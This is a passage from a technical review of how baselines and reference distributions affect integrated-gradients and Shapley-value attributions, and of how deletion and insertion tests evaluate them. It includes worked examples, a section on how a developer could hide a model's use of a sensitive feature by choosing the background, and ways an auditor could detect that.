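Geiger and colleagues prove that a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the scan only in the features responsible for the prediction, gives every other feature an attribution of zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero wherever the two images match. The attributions can therefore miss a feature the classifier relies on if the generator leaves it unchanged. Suppose a classifier detects collapsed lungs partly from a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray. If the generator repairs the lung but leaves the marker, the marker gets no attribution. The classifier's score for the repaired X-ray would stay high, however, which would break the first condition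 and signal a problem. A generator guided by the classifier might erase the marker and so reveal the classifier's reliance on it, but the same guidance can produce meaningless changes that fool the classifier. Geiger and colleagues included the unguided diffusion model to rule out this circularity.

They also prove that the upper bound on attribution error is lower for baselines closer to the perfect counterfactual. The actual error may not be lower, because a baseline with a higher bound can still have a smaller error.

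The marked regions are also an imperfect standard, because they show where the disease is, which may differ from what the classifier uses. Geiger and colleagues removed pixels in the order given by an attribution map confined to these regions, and the classifier's confidence did not fall as quickly as they expected on any of the datasets. They could not tell whether the classifier was using information outside these regions or reacting to the unnatural images.

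### Baselines with a neutral prediction

All of these baselines are defined by what the input looks like. In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) starts from the output instead and asks why the model predicts f(x) rather than a neutral prediction f₀, the best guess without any information about the case. This is the mean price for a house-price model and the frequency of each class for a classifier.

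The average input need not produce this prediction. Hentschel's example is

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂,

where both features vary independently around 0 with variance 1. The average output is 2, but the output at the average input (0, 0) is 1.

Many inputs can share the neutral prediction. If the neutral bill is 4, then (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) are all neutral baselines for the bill of 6. They give attributions of (3.5, −1.5), (0, 2) and (−4, 6). The attributions sum to 2 each time, but how that total is divided between the two features depends on which neutral baseline is used.

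Hentschel therefore averages over real examples with nearly neutral predictions:

1. For each training example, compute the gap r between its prediction and f₀.
2. Give the example a weight proportional to exp(−½(r/τ)²), where the bandwidth τ controls how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows.
3. Adjust the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction is exactly f₀.
4. Average the integrated gradients from all the examples, using these weights.

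For Hentschel's function at the input (3, 1), where the output is 5, three choices of baseline give:

| Baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All examples (expected gradients) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Nearly neutral examples | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3 |

The average input gives the wrong total for Hentschel's question. Expected gradients gives the right total here, because the predictions average f₀, but divides it differently among the features. Nearly neutral examples tend to have a higher x₂ than the full dataset, so an x₂ of 1 differs less from theirs.

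These methods give similar average attributions but can differ on individual cases. On small images of handwritten digits, the average importance of each pixel was almost the same under expected gradients and Hentschel's method, with a correlation of 0.989, but the two agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55% of the images. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the correlation was 0.996, but the top feature for an individual house differed in roughly 17–20% of cases when Hentschel compared the neutral baselines with the alternatives. Hentschel's method was also faster, taking 1.5 seconds for 1,000 houses against 18.7 for expected gradients, because it needed only about 120 baselines instead of 1,000.

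Theory determines how τ should shrink as the data grow but not what value to use, so Hentschel suggests a low percentile of the gaps, such as the fifth. The user must also choose a population, since the neutral prediction depends on it. Hentschel accepts that other questions call for other references. For example, accepted applications are the natural baselines for explaining why a bank rejected an application rather than accepting it. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), also by Hentschel, applies the same idea to Shapley values.

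### Changing the path

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) also defines the reference by its prediction, but uses one that gives every class the same probability. This can conflict with Hentschel's idea of neutrality. If 2% of patients have a disease, a predicted risk of 10% is above Hentschel's neutral value but below *FRInGe*'s, which is 50%.

Their method needs no baseline image at the start. It first finds the shortest route from the model's prediction for the photograph to the uniform prediction, using the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability turns a distribution into a point on a sphere, where the shortest route is an arc. The method then changes the photograph in small steps so that its predictions roughly follow this route, and adds up the gradients along the way.

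This removes the straight line and the need to pick a colour, but the path still ends at some image, and completeness holds relative to that image, whose prediction may not be uniform. Limiting the size of each step usually makes the sum more accurate but leaves the final prediction further from its target. The end point also depends on the starting photograph and the method's smoothing, so two photographs generally have different baselines.

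Martino and Tschiatschek compared the method with ten others on six image classifiers. On five of the six, it had the best average on an insertion score that measures whether attribution sizes match changes in the model's confidence. On ordinary insertion and deletion scores, the best of the ten others was a method whose path gradually blurs the image. They suggest this may be partly because the tests also blur pixels.

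*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* keeps a conventional baseline and changes only the path, so completeness still holds. It decomposes x − x′ by singular value decomposition, which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size, and adds the largest patterns first to keep fine-grained noise out of the early steps. A pixel that equals its baseline may still get some credit, because the first few patterns can move it away from that value before later ones bring it back. The paper proves that its path is the best way to add detail under a limit on complexity, but cautions that this does not make the attributions faithful to the model.

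A third approach keeps the same path but reweights the gradients along it. At each step, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* divides the change in output among the features using weights proportional to exp(g²/τ), where g is a feature's gradient and a larger τ makes the weights more even. The paper reports attributions that are, on average, about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. Its main comparisons still use a black baseline, "following standard practice".

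This formula omits the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so black pixels can receive credit even with a black baseline. Features that the model ignores can also receive credit, because a gradient of zero still gives a weight of exp(0) = 1 before scaling. The method therefore violates sensitivity, though it still satisfies completeness. For example, if a model takes two features and returns the first, raising the first from 0 to 1 with the paper's recommended setting of τ = 3 gives it an attribution of 0.58, and the irrelevant second feature gets the other 0.42.

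## Reference distributions in Shapley values

Integrated gradients moves all the features gradually from the baseline to the input, whereas Shapley values treat each feature as either present or absent. Shapley values need no gradients, so they also work for decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. But they need an output for every combination of present and absent features, so the user must still choose what to put in place of the absent ones.

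### The formula

Shapley values divide a group's earnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the amount by which their arrival raises the earnings when members join one at a time, averaged over all possible joining orders.

To apply this to a model, treat its n features as the members. Let v(S), the value function, be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The attribution of feature i is

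φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With two features, each arrives first in half of the orders, so

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ],

where ∅ is the empty set.

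If absent features have the value 1, the earlier bill for 2 hours at a rate of 3 is 1 with both features absent, 2 with only the hours present, 3 with only the rate present, and 6 with both present. The hours raise the bill from 1 to 2 if added first and from 3 to 6 if added second, so their Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. The rate raises it from 1 to 3 if added first and from 2 to 6 if added second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3.

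Integrated gradients gave the same answer from the baseline (1, 1). Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods always agree on products of features and on sums of one-feature functions. They can disagree on other functions, such as the smaller of two numbers. From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (5, 1), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the second feature, which is the smaller one along the whole line. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, because the output stays at 0 until both features have arrived. (Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, print 2.5 and −1.5 for this example, but their own formula gives ½ and ½.)

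Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a group's earnings among its members satisfies symmetry and the game-theoretic versions of completeness, sensitivity and linearity. Symmetry means that members who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal shares.

These conditions, however, apply to the value function v, not to the model f itself. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers have built different value functions from the same f, so one prediction has many Shapley values. Each is the unique fair division of its own v, but the proof is no basis for preferring one v to another.

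Covert and colleagues' framework of removal-based explanation separates three choices: how to remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour to explain, and how to summarise the effects of the removals. The choice of reference distribution is part of the first. For the third, one could remove each feature alone, for example, or average over all coalitions. Shapley's conditions are an argument for averaging over all coalitions, but they don't determine how to remove features.

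### Four value functions

In what follows, x_S denotes the input's values on the features in S, and R is the set of remaining, absent features. Other capital letters denote random draws from a reference distribution, usually the training data.

| Version | v(S) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | f(x_S, x′_R) | Why does this input score differently from the input x′? |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | How does the output change, on average, when someone enters these values into the model? |
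| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | What output would we expect if we knew only these features? |
| Causal | E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] | What output would we expect if someone set these features in the real world? |

*InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the single-baseline, marginal and conditional versions of Shapley values as the three most popular. The marginal version takes a random row of the data, overwrites the present features with the input's values, runs the model, and averages the outputs over many rows. The conditional version uses only rows that match the input on the present features. If the only present feature is an age of 35, the marginal version can combine that age with a retired person's pension, whereas the conditional version uses only people aged 35.

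When all features are absent, the marginal, conditional and causal versions give the model's average output. The attributions therefore add up to f(x) minus that average.

The marginal version draws all the absent features from the same row, so it keeps the links among them but breaks their links with the present features. Some implementations draw each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this changes even the sum of the attributions. Suppose f is x₁ · x₂, and both features are 0 in half the rows and both are 1 in the other half. The average output is 0.5 over whole rows but 0.25 over separate draws. At the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, the attributions therefore add up to 0.5 with whole rows and 0.75 with separate draws.

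The causal version comes from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). The notation do(X_S = x_S) means setting the features to these values rather than observing them. For example, setting a person's exercise to five hours a week would change their resting pulse, but setting their pulse with a drug would not change how much they exercise. A feature's attribution covers its total effect on the prediction, which the method can split into a direct effect and an effect through other features. The user has to supply the causal relations.

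Papers use "interventional" for two of these versions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use it for the marginal version, which intervenes on the model's inputs. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, uses it for the causal version, where the intervention is on the real-world variables those inputs represent.

### Two features that are always equal

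Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example small enough to work out in full. The model returns its first feature and ignores the second:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. They might record whether an applicant has a mortgage and whether the applicant pays mortgage interest. The input is (1, 1).

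| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is present. The marginal version draws x₁ at random, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional version uses only rows with x₂ = 1, where x₁ is also 1, so the output is 1. The attributions are:

- Marginal: x₁ gets ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and x₂ gets ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.
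- Conditional: x₁ gets ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25, and x₂ also gets ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25.

The causal Shapley values depend on why the features are equal. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, and the values are (0.5, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and the values are (0.25, 0.25). All of x₂'s credit is indirect in this case, because the model doesn't use x₂.

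Now let g be a model that returns x₂ instead. The two models give the same output on every row that can occur. The conditional attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for both models, while the marginal ones are (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g. Most of the dispute between the two versions is about whether f and g should get different explanations.

### True to the model

Sundararajan and Najmi object that the conditional version credits features the model does not use. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and it used only three. The conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. An auditor who had required a developer to leave out a feature could wrongly conclude from such attributions that the model still used it.

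They also found the conditional version very sensitive to sparse data. If none of the patient's measurements, recorded to several decimal places, occurs elsewhere in the dataset, then once any feature is present, the only matching row is the patient's own. The first feature added therefore gets the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average, and the later ones get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same attribution, regardless of the model. Counting nearby rows as matches avoids this, but in their experiments the attributions changed with how near a row had to be.

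Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with a causal argument about the model. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers the model receives as input. The characteristics may influence one another, but the output depends only on the numbers. To find out what one number does, we should set it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as the marginal version does. This argument holds even if the features are dependent in the real world.

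This argument changed the interpretation of SHAP, the most widely used software for these attributions. According to *shapr* (2025), Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation when they introduced SHAP in 2017, but their method calculated it using the marginal expectation. They regarded this as an approximation that assumes independent features. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal expectation was the right quantity, and that attempts to bring SHAP closer to its original definition made it worse.

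Their experiments are less persuasive than their argument. For linear models with coefficients αⱼ, they took the correct attribution of feature j to be αⱼ times the feature's value minus its mean, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), and the marginal version came closer to this than the conditional one. But that formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal version could differ from it only through estimation error.

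### True to the data

Critics of the marginal version usually object that it runs the model on impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a row can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". Training doesn't constrain a network's output for such a row, but that output is still used to compute the attribution.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much this matters on artificial outlier-detection data. Each row had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so a good explanation should give those features the five largest attributions. The marginal version failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and for two thirds at the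 highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

The marginal version failed because it created its own outliers. Putting some features from a row of zeros into a row of ones produces the pattern the model had learned to detect. But the test suits the conditional version, since only the correlations make these rows unusual. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of their artificial data, which no one knows for real data.

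Their other objection is that a developer can hide a model's use of a feature. If other columns reveal a person's sex, as the values "husband" and "wife" do, the developer can rebuild the model to infer sex from them and ignore the sex column. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. The marginal version gave sex an overall attribution of zero for the new network, while the conditional version explained both networks similarly.

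The marginal version's zero is defensible if an auditor wants to know which columns the network uses, because the new network no longer responds to the sex column. The zero doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still vary with sex, and the conditional version is better suited to that question.

In another experiment, they trained a model to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained a new model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten. The conditional attributions for the original model closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each drug. A conditional attribution for a good model therefore reflects how informative a feature is, whether or not the model relies on it.

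### Choosing by application

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. The marginal version is true to the model, and the conditional version is true to the data. They trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index (BMI) and found that the conditional version still gave BMI credit, because BMI correlates with waist circumference and other features the model did use. They suggest this could usefully reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers excluded.

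Chen and colleagues support their position with two tests. One involves loan applicants who want to lower their predicted risk of default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by attribution and then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

This result was almost guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds of default. For a linear model, as Chen and colleagues themselves note, a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises the test for a different reason, arguing that being true to the model separates it from the setting where people use it. An applicant who moves one feature to its average can't expect the others to stay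 the same. For instance, a higher income would probably also change the size of the loan they ask for.

The other test comes from biology, where researchers care more about the genes than the model. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it gave credit to genes the model had dropped.

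Marginal attributions worked about as well as conditional ones when the model was an Elastic Net regression, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional attributions took six hours. So a researcher who wants to spread credit among correlated features can do it by choosing a suitable model instead of by changing v(S).

Watson takes a similar view of the marginal, conditional and causal versions, calling each "the right answer to a different question". The field has not settled on this view. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, although SHAP itself uses the marginal one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial, and it lists Sundararajan and Najmi as supporters of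 the conditional version, although they criticise it.

Conditional Shapley values are hard to use in practice because users usually don't know the distribution of absent features given the present ones and have to estimate it for many subsets of features.

### How often impossible inputs occur

In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) count the impossible inputs directly, using rules that hold in a database. In their loan application example, age determines life stage, so an input that pairs age 35 with "older" instead of "middle" is impossible. Their method allows only combinations consistent with such rules. For one applicant, standard SHAP ranked life stage first, with an attribution of +0.2299, while their method gave life stage exactly zero and ranked age first. Both calculations used every subset and every background row, so random sampling did not cause the difference.

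They then built a test function whose output depends only on age for every possible applicant. For impossible combinations of age and life stage, the function adds an arbitrary amount scaled by δ. Standard SHAP broke the rule in 31.8% of the coalitions it evaluated, and it ranked life stage first more and more often as δ rose from 0 to 10. An estimated conditional distribution still broke the rule in 4.8% of coalitions. It was less affected by δ, but ranked life stage first for a substantial share of applicants across that whole range.

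Impossible inputs were even more common in real data. On datasets where the rules were dependencies of this kind, an average of 64–74% of coalitions broke at least one rule, depending on the estimator. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this alone does not show that the explanations are wrong, since that depends on what the model does with the impossible inputs. Their test function is designed to give unreasonable outputs for such inputs, but a smooth model might give quite reasonable outputs for a 35-year-old labelled "older". Some of the rules can also be wrong, because they come from patterns in the data, and a small dataset can contain a pattern by chance.

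### The background as a set of contrasts

The rows that supply values for absent features are known as the background dataset. In the marginal version, each row acts as a baseline of its own. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove that the marginal attributions for a background of m rows are the average of the attributions from each row used as a single baseline:

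φᵢ = (1/m) × [ φᵢ(row 1) + … + φᵢ(row m) ].

The proof only swaps the order of two averages, one over rows and one over the orders in which features arrive. We can check the result on the model that returns x₁. With the baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 1) gets attributions (1, 0). With the baseline (1, 1), which equals the input, it gets (0, 0). The average is (0.5, 0), as before. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over baselines in the same way. The conditional version has no fixed set of baselines, because the matching rows change with S.

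A marginal attribution therefore summarises m comparisons, each between the input and one row. Chen, Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with a network that predicts death within 15 years. For a 67-year-old man, a background drawn from the general population makes age and sex the main reasons for his high predicted risk. That is correct but of little use to a doctor, who would be unlikely to compare him with people in their thirties. Against a background of men over 60, age and sex no longer matter, and he may have no particular cause for concern.

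A different background can also reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a lender's model adds 1 to an applicant's risk score for each late payment, and an applicant has two. If applicants in the training data average three, the attribution is 2 − 3 = −1, and late payments appear to help the application. If the background is instead similar applicants whom the lender accepted, and they average one, the attribution is 2 − 1 = +1, and late payments count towards the rejection. Both attributions are correct, but a rejected applicant who saw only the first might conclude that late payments don't matter.

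Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, describe the same reversal and conclude that the background should match the question. A background of the whole training set shows how an applicant differs from everyone else. They propose using counterfactuals instead, which are similar applicants who got a different decision, and use the 100 nearest in their experiments. This background did best on three public datasets when they scored explanations by how well these helped to overturn a decision. They designed the method for that purpose, so the score gives little evidence about other uses.

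They also warn that an attribution does not show which way to change a feature. Two applicants can have the same attribution for a feature even though one needs to raise it and the other to lower it. Their method therefore reports whether the applicant's value is above or below the average of the counterfactuals.

A background can also exclude a feature from the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected applicant's baseline should have the same age as the applicant, because the applicant can't become younger. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the attributions cover only what the applicant could change. Watson goes further and lets the person requesting the explanation choose both the outcome to compare with and the features to hold fixed.

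Even the division between individual effects and interactions depends on the background. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, connect Shapley values to functional ANOVA, a statistical method that splits a function into main effects of single features and interactions between several. A feature's main effect is the change in output when it alone becomes present. With two features, each one's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of the interaction. For the bill of 2 hours at a rate of 3:

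| Baseline (hours, rate) | Main effect of hours | Main effect of rate | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | (2, 3) |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 2 | (5, 1) |

With (0, 0) as the reference, the bill is entirely an interaction effect, since neither feature has any effect without the other. With (0, 2) as the reference, two thirds of the bill is a main effect of the hours. A statement such as "these two features interact strongly" therefore needs a reference state, as an attribution does.

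### Sampling the background

Running a model on every training row for every coalition takes a lot of computation, so most users of SHAP take a small sample of rows. A different sample gives a different average, and so different attributions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, using background samples of 100 rows, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials. They explained the same predictions five times with different random samples, for several kinds of model and four datasets on income, credit and diabetes.

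The results often disagreed, even for predictions the model made with high confidence. In one example, a network rejected a loan application, and the first run gave loan size, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main reasons. A second run on the same network and applicant gave savings, checking account status and credit history instead.

Some of this variation may come from sampling coalitions rather than from the background. SHAP's standard estimator samples coalitions when there are too many to evaluate, and Hwang and colleagues could not fully control this randomness. They evaluated at most 1,024 coalitions per explanation, which covers every coalition in the datasets with eight or ten features but only a fraction of the 65,536 in the loan example, which had 16 features.

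They also compared resampling the background with retraining the model from a different random start. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling on the smaller datasets and less on the larger ones. The results also depended on the measure of disagreement. The distance between two lists of attributions could be small even when the top feature had changed, because features with nearly equal attributions easily swap ranks.

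A larger sample should help, and Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work that found more stable attributions with 1,000 rows than with 100. But computing time is an obstacle. Even with 100 rows, explaining 9,000 predictions once took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

Another common remedy is to cluster the training data and use the cluster centres as the background. This made the attributions more consistent from run to run, but they could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. A random sample gives a noisy estimate of the full-data attributions, whereas cluster centres define a different reference distribution and therefore different attributions. Repeating the calculation with new clusters would not reveal the difference.

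### Manipulated backgrounds

A dishonest developer can also hide a model's use of a sensitive feature through the choice of background. This doesn't require changing the model, whereas Frye and colleagues' altered network had to be retrained.

Suppose an employer scores applicants as

score = 2 × man + experience,

where "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and experience is 0 or 2. Half of the applicants are men, half of each sex have experience, and the average score is 2. A woman without experience scores 0. With all applicants as the background, her attributions are 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1 for sex and 0 − 1 = −1 for experience. The explanation shows that being a woman cost her a point.

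Now the employer uses only experienced women as the background. Sex gets 2 × (0 − 0) = 0, and experience gets 0 − 2 = −2. The model, the applicant and the total of −2 have not changed, but the explanation now attributes the whole −2 to experience and no longer shows the discrimination.

Completeness offers a partial check. An auditor who knows the true average score for all applicants can check whether the attributions add up to the applicant's score minus that average. This would catch many crude manipulations, but not this one, because experienced women also score 2 on average. The auditor could catch it by counting the men in the employer's background, or by comparing the full range of scores, since everyone in that background scores exactly 2 while applicants in general score 0, 2 or 4.

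Smaller distortions are harder to detect. In a random sample of 100 applicants, the share of women will often be several percentage points away from 50%. A background with 60% women is therefore only mildly suspicious, yet it shrinks the attribution to sex from −1 to −0.8. A developer could also draw many random samples and publish the most flattering one. An auditor can avoid both problems by drawing the background at random from the full data and repeating the calculation with several samples. This requires access to the data and the model, which an applicant who receives only a list of attributions does not have.

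## Testing attributions by removing features

Different baselines and backgrounds produce different attributions for the same prediction, so researchers have looked for experiments that show which attributions are better. The most common experiment is to remove the features that an attribution ranks highest. If the model's output depends on those features, it should fall quickly.

A deletion score turns this idea into a number:

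1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top feature with an absent state, such as black for a pixel, then run the model and record its output.
3. Leave that feature replaced, replace the next one as well, and continue to the end of the ranking.
4. Plot the output against the share of features replaced, and take the area under the curve. A lower area is better, because it means the output fell sooner.

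An insertion score instead starts with every feature in its absent state and restores the features from highest attribution to lowest, so a larger area is better. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that restoring the k most important features gives the same input as deleting all the others. An insertion score is therefore the deletion score of the reversed ranking.

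Sarpong and Commey consider it an advantage that these scores need no human annotation. But they warn that both scores depend on the absent state used to represent a removed feature.

### A linear example

The model f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 1.3 at the input (0.1, 1). The table shows how much the output falls when one feature moves to its absent state, and then the deletion score for each order of removal. For simplicity, the score here is the sum of the outputs after each removal.

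| Absent state | Fall from removing x₁ | Fall from removing x₂ | Score with x₁ first | Score with x₂ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | −6.0 | −4.7 |

An attribution that ranks x₂ first gets the better (lower) score when the absent state is 0. Changing the absent state to −1 gives the better score to an attribution that ranks x₁ first, even though the model and the input are the same in both rows.

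In a linear model with weights wᵢ, moving feature i to the absent state bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is also the attribution that integrated gradients gives the feature from the baseline b. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore gets the best possible score when the absent state is 0, and with a baseline of −1 it gets the best possible score when the absent state is −1. These scores are not evidence that either baseline is a good one, because each test uses the same reference state as the method it scores. The loan test by Chen and colleagues had the same flaw.

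### Rankings of methods on photographs

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found a similar dependence in large networks. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet50 classifier and over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They then repeated the test with other absent states, including constant colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much that someone could favour a method by choosing the absent state that suits it.

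Insertion rankings were much steadier in a comparison that used 11 absent states and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. At each step, they measured how far the altered picture was from the training data by comparing its activations in the network's second-to-last layer with those of the nearest training image. By this measure, out-of-distribution pictures contributed about 80% of the insertion score but only about 20% of the deletion score.

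An insertion test begins with a picture entirely in the absent state. Picard and colleagues suggest that, whichever absent state the test uses, the best scores go to attributions that turn this picture into something familiar in the fewest steps. Their measurements fit this explanation for steady rankings but don't prove it, because rankings would also be steady if some methods were simply better. On a vision transformer, insertion rankings were less steady than on ResNet50, and deletion rankings were just as unreliable.

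They also state two propositions about which methods do best on linear models, depending on the absent state. If the absent state is zero, the best methods are those that rank features by weight times value, wᵢxᵢ. For a linear model, these include integrated gradients with a zero baseline, the gradient multiplied by the input, occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) and RISE (which averages the output over random masks). If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the best methods are those that rank features by weight alone, such as the plain gradient.

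The proposition about noise has a sign error. The noise raises a feature by ½ on average, so with positive weights it raises the output instead of lowering it. With weights of 3 and 1, adding noise to the heavier feature first raises the output to an average of 1.5 above its original value and then 2 above, for a sum of 3.5. Starting with the lighter feature gives 0.5 and then 2, for a sum of 2.5, which is the better deletion score. The proposition would be correct if the test subtracted the noise. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on both weights and inputs when the absent state is zero, but only on the weights when it is noise.

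### Removing information without making the picture strange

Picard and colleagues want an absent state to remove information, which they measure by how far the network's class scores fall, and to keep the picture close to the training data. Among the existing absent states they tested, those that removed more information also pushed pictures further out of distribution. Jain and colleagues, for example, found that blurring disturbed a ResNet less than flat colours did, but they could still roughly recognise the subject of a photograph they had blurred completely.

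Generative models seem to offer a solution, because they can fill a gap with realistic content that fits its surroundings. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared five ways of replacing random image patches, recording the network's confidence in its original class. Confidence stayed highest when a diffusion model filled the gaps. It fell steeply when the replacement patches were copied from a random training image, because they didn't fit the rest of the picture, even though each came from a real photograph.

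Blücher and colleagues treat high confidence after removal as a sign that the test is reliable. Picard and colleagues argue that it can mean the information is still there. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow in the background. If a deletion test removes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow, so the classifier's most important evidence appears not to matter. In another example, one attribution selected pixels at random and another selected them in a structured way. The generative model rebuilt much the same picture from both, and the deletion scores were identical.

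This disagreement resembles the one between marginal and conditional Shapley values. A generated patch, like a conditional expectation, depends on the rest of the picture, so removing a feature has little effect on the model's output if it can be predicted from the other features.

The effect of a given replacement for removed features also depends on the network. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks that were trained differently. When they filled patches with the average colour of the dataset, one network soon lost confidence, while the second kept recognising heavily covered pictures. The second network's developers had trained it on strongly altered images, and it had apparently learned to ignore flat patches.

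Picard and colleagues therefore make a separate absent state for each network. They start from an image whose frequencies have the same strengths as in an average training image, then adjust the phases of those frequencies until the activations in the second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible. The last layer then receives almost no signal, so the class scores come almost entirely from its bias terms. The resulting images looked very different from one network to another. They balanced removing information against staying close to the training data better than existing absent states did.

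Some of this improvement follows from the method itself, because an image that sends no signal to the last layer will do well on any measure based on class scores. Zero activations may also be abnormal for a network, since every training image may produce large ones. The optimisation controls only the complete image, so the network may still respond to a piece of it inside a photograph as a meaningful feature. A better trade-off would not show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

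### Subtracting one score from the other

Blücher and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less compute. They subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the difference the symmetric relevance gain.

Their reasoning starts from a random ranking, which has the same average score, R, in both tests. If outputs run from 0 to 1, a good ranking can at best lower the deletion score from R to 0 and raise the insertion score from R to 1. An absent state that quickly destroys the network's confidence might give R = 0.2, which leaves little room for deletion scores to differ. A gentle one might give R = 0.7, which leaves little room for insertion scores to differ. Adding the two improvements over a random ranking removes R:

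(R − deletion) + (insertion − R) = insertion − deletion.

One study combined five absent states, four patch counts and two networks into 40 versions of the test, and used each to rank six attribution methods and a random order on 100 photographs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings by deletion score and 23 by insertion score, but only 7 by the difference between the two scores. Those 7 rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

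But subtraction cancels only R. In the linear example with an absent state of 0, the difference is 2.0 for the order with x₂ first and 0.6 for the order with x₁ first. With an absent state of −1, it is 4.0 for x₂ first and 6.6 for x₁ first, so which order has the larger difference still depends on the absent state. Picard and colleagues repeated the test on photographs with 12 attribution methods and ten absent states, and found the difference as unstable as the separate scores. They think Blücher and colleagues found more agreement because none of the absent states in that study removed a lot of information.

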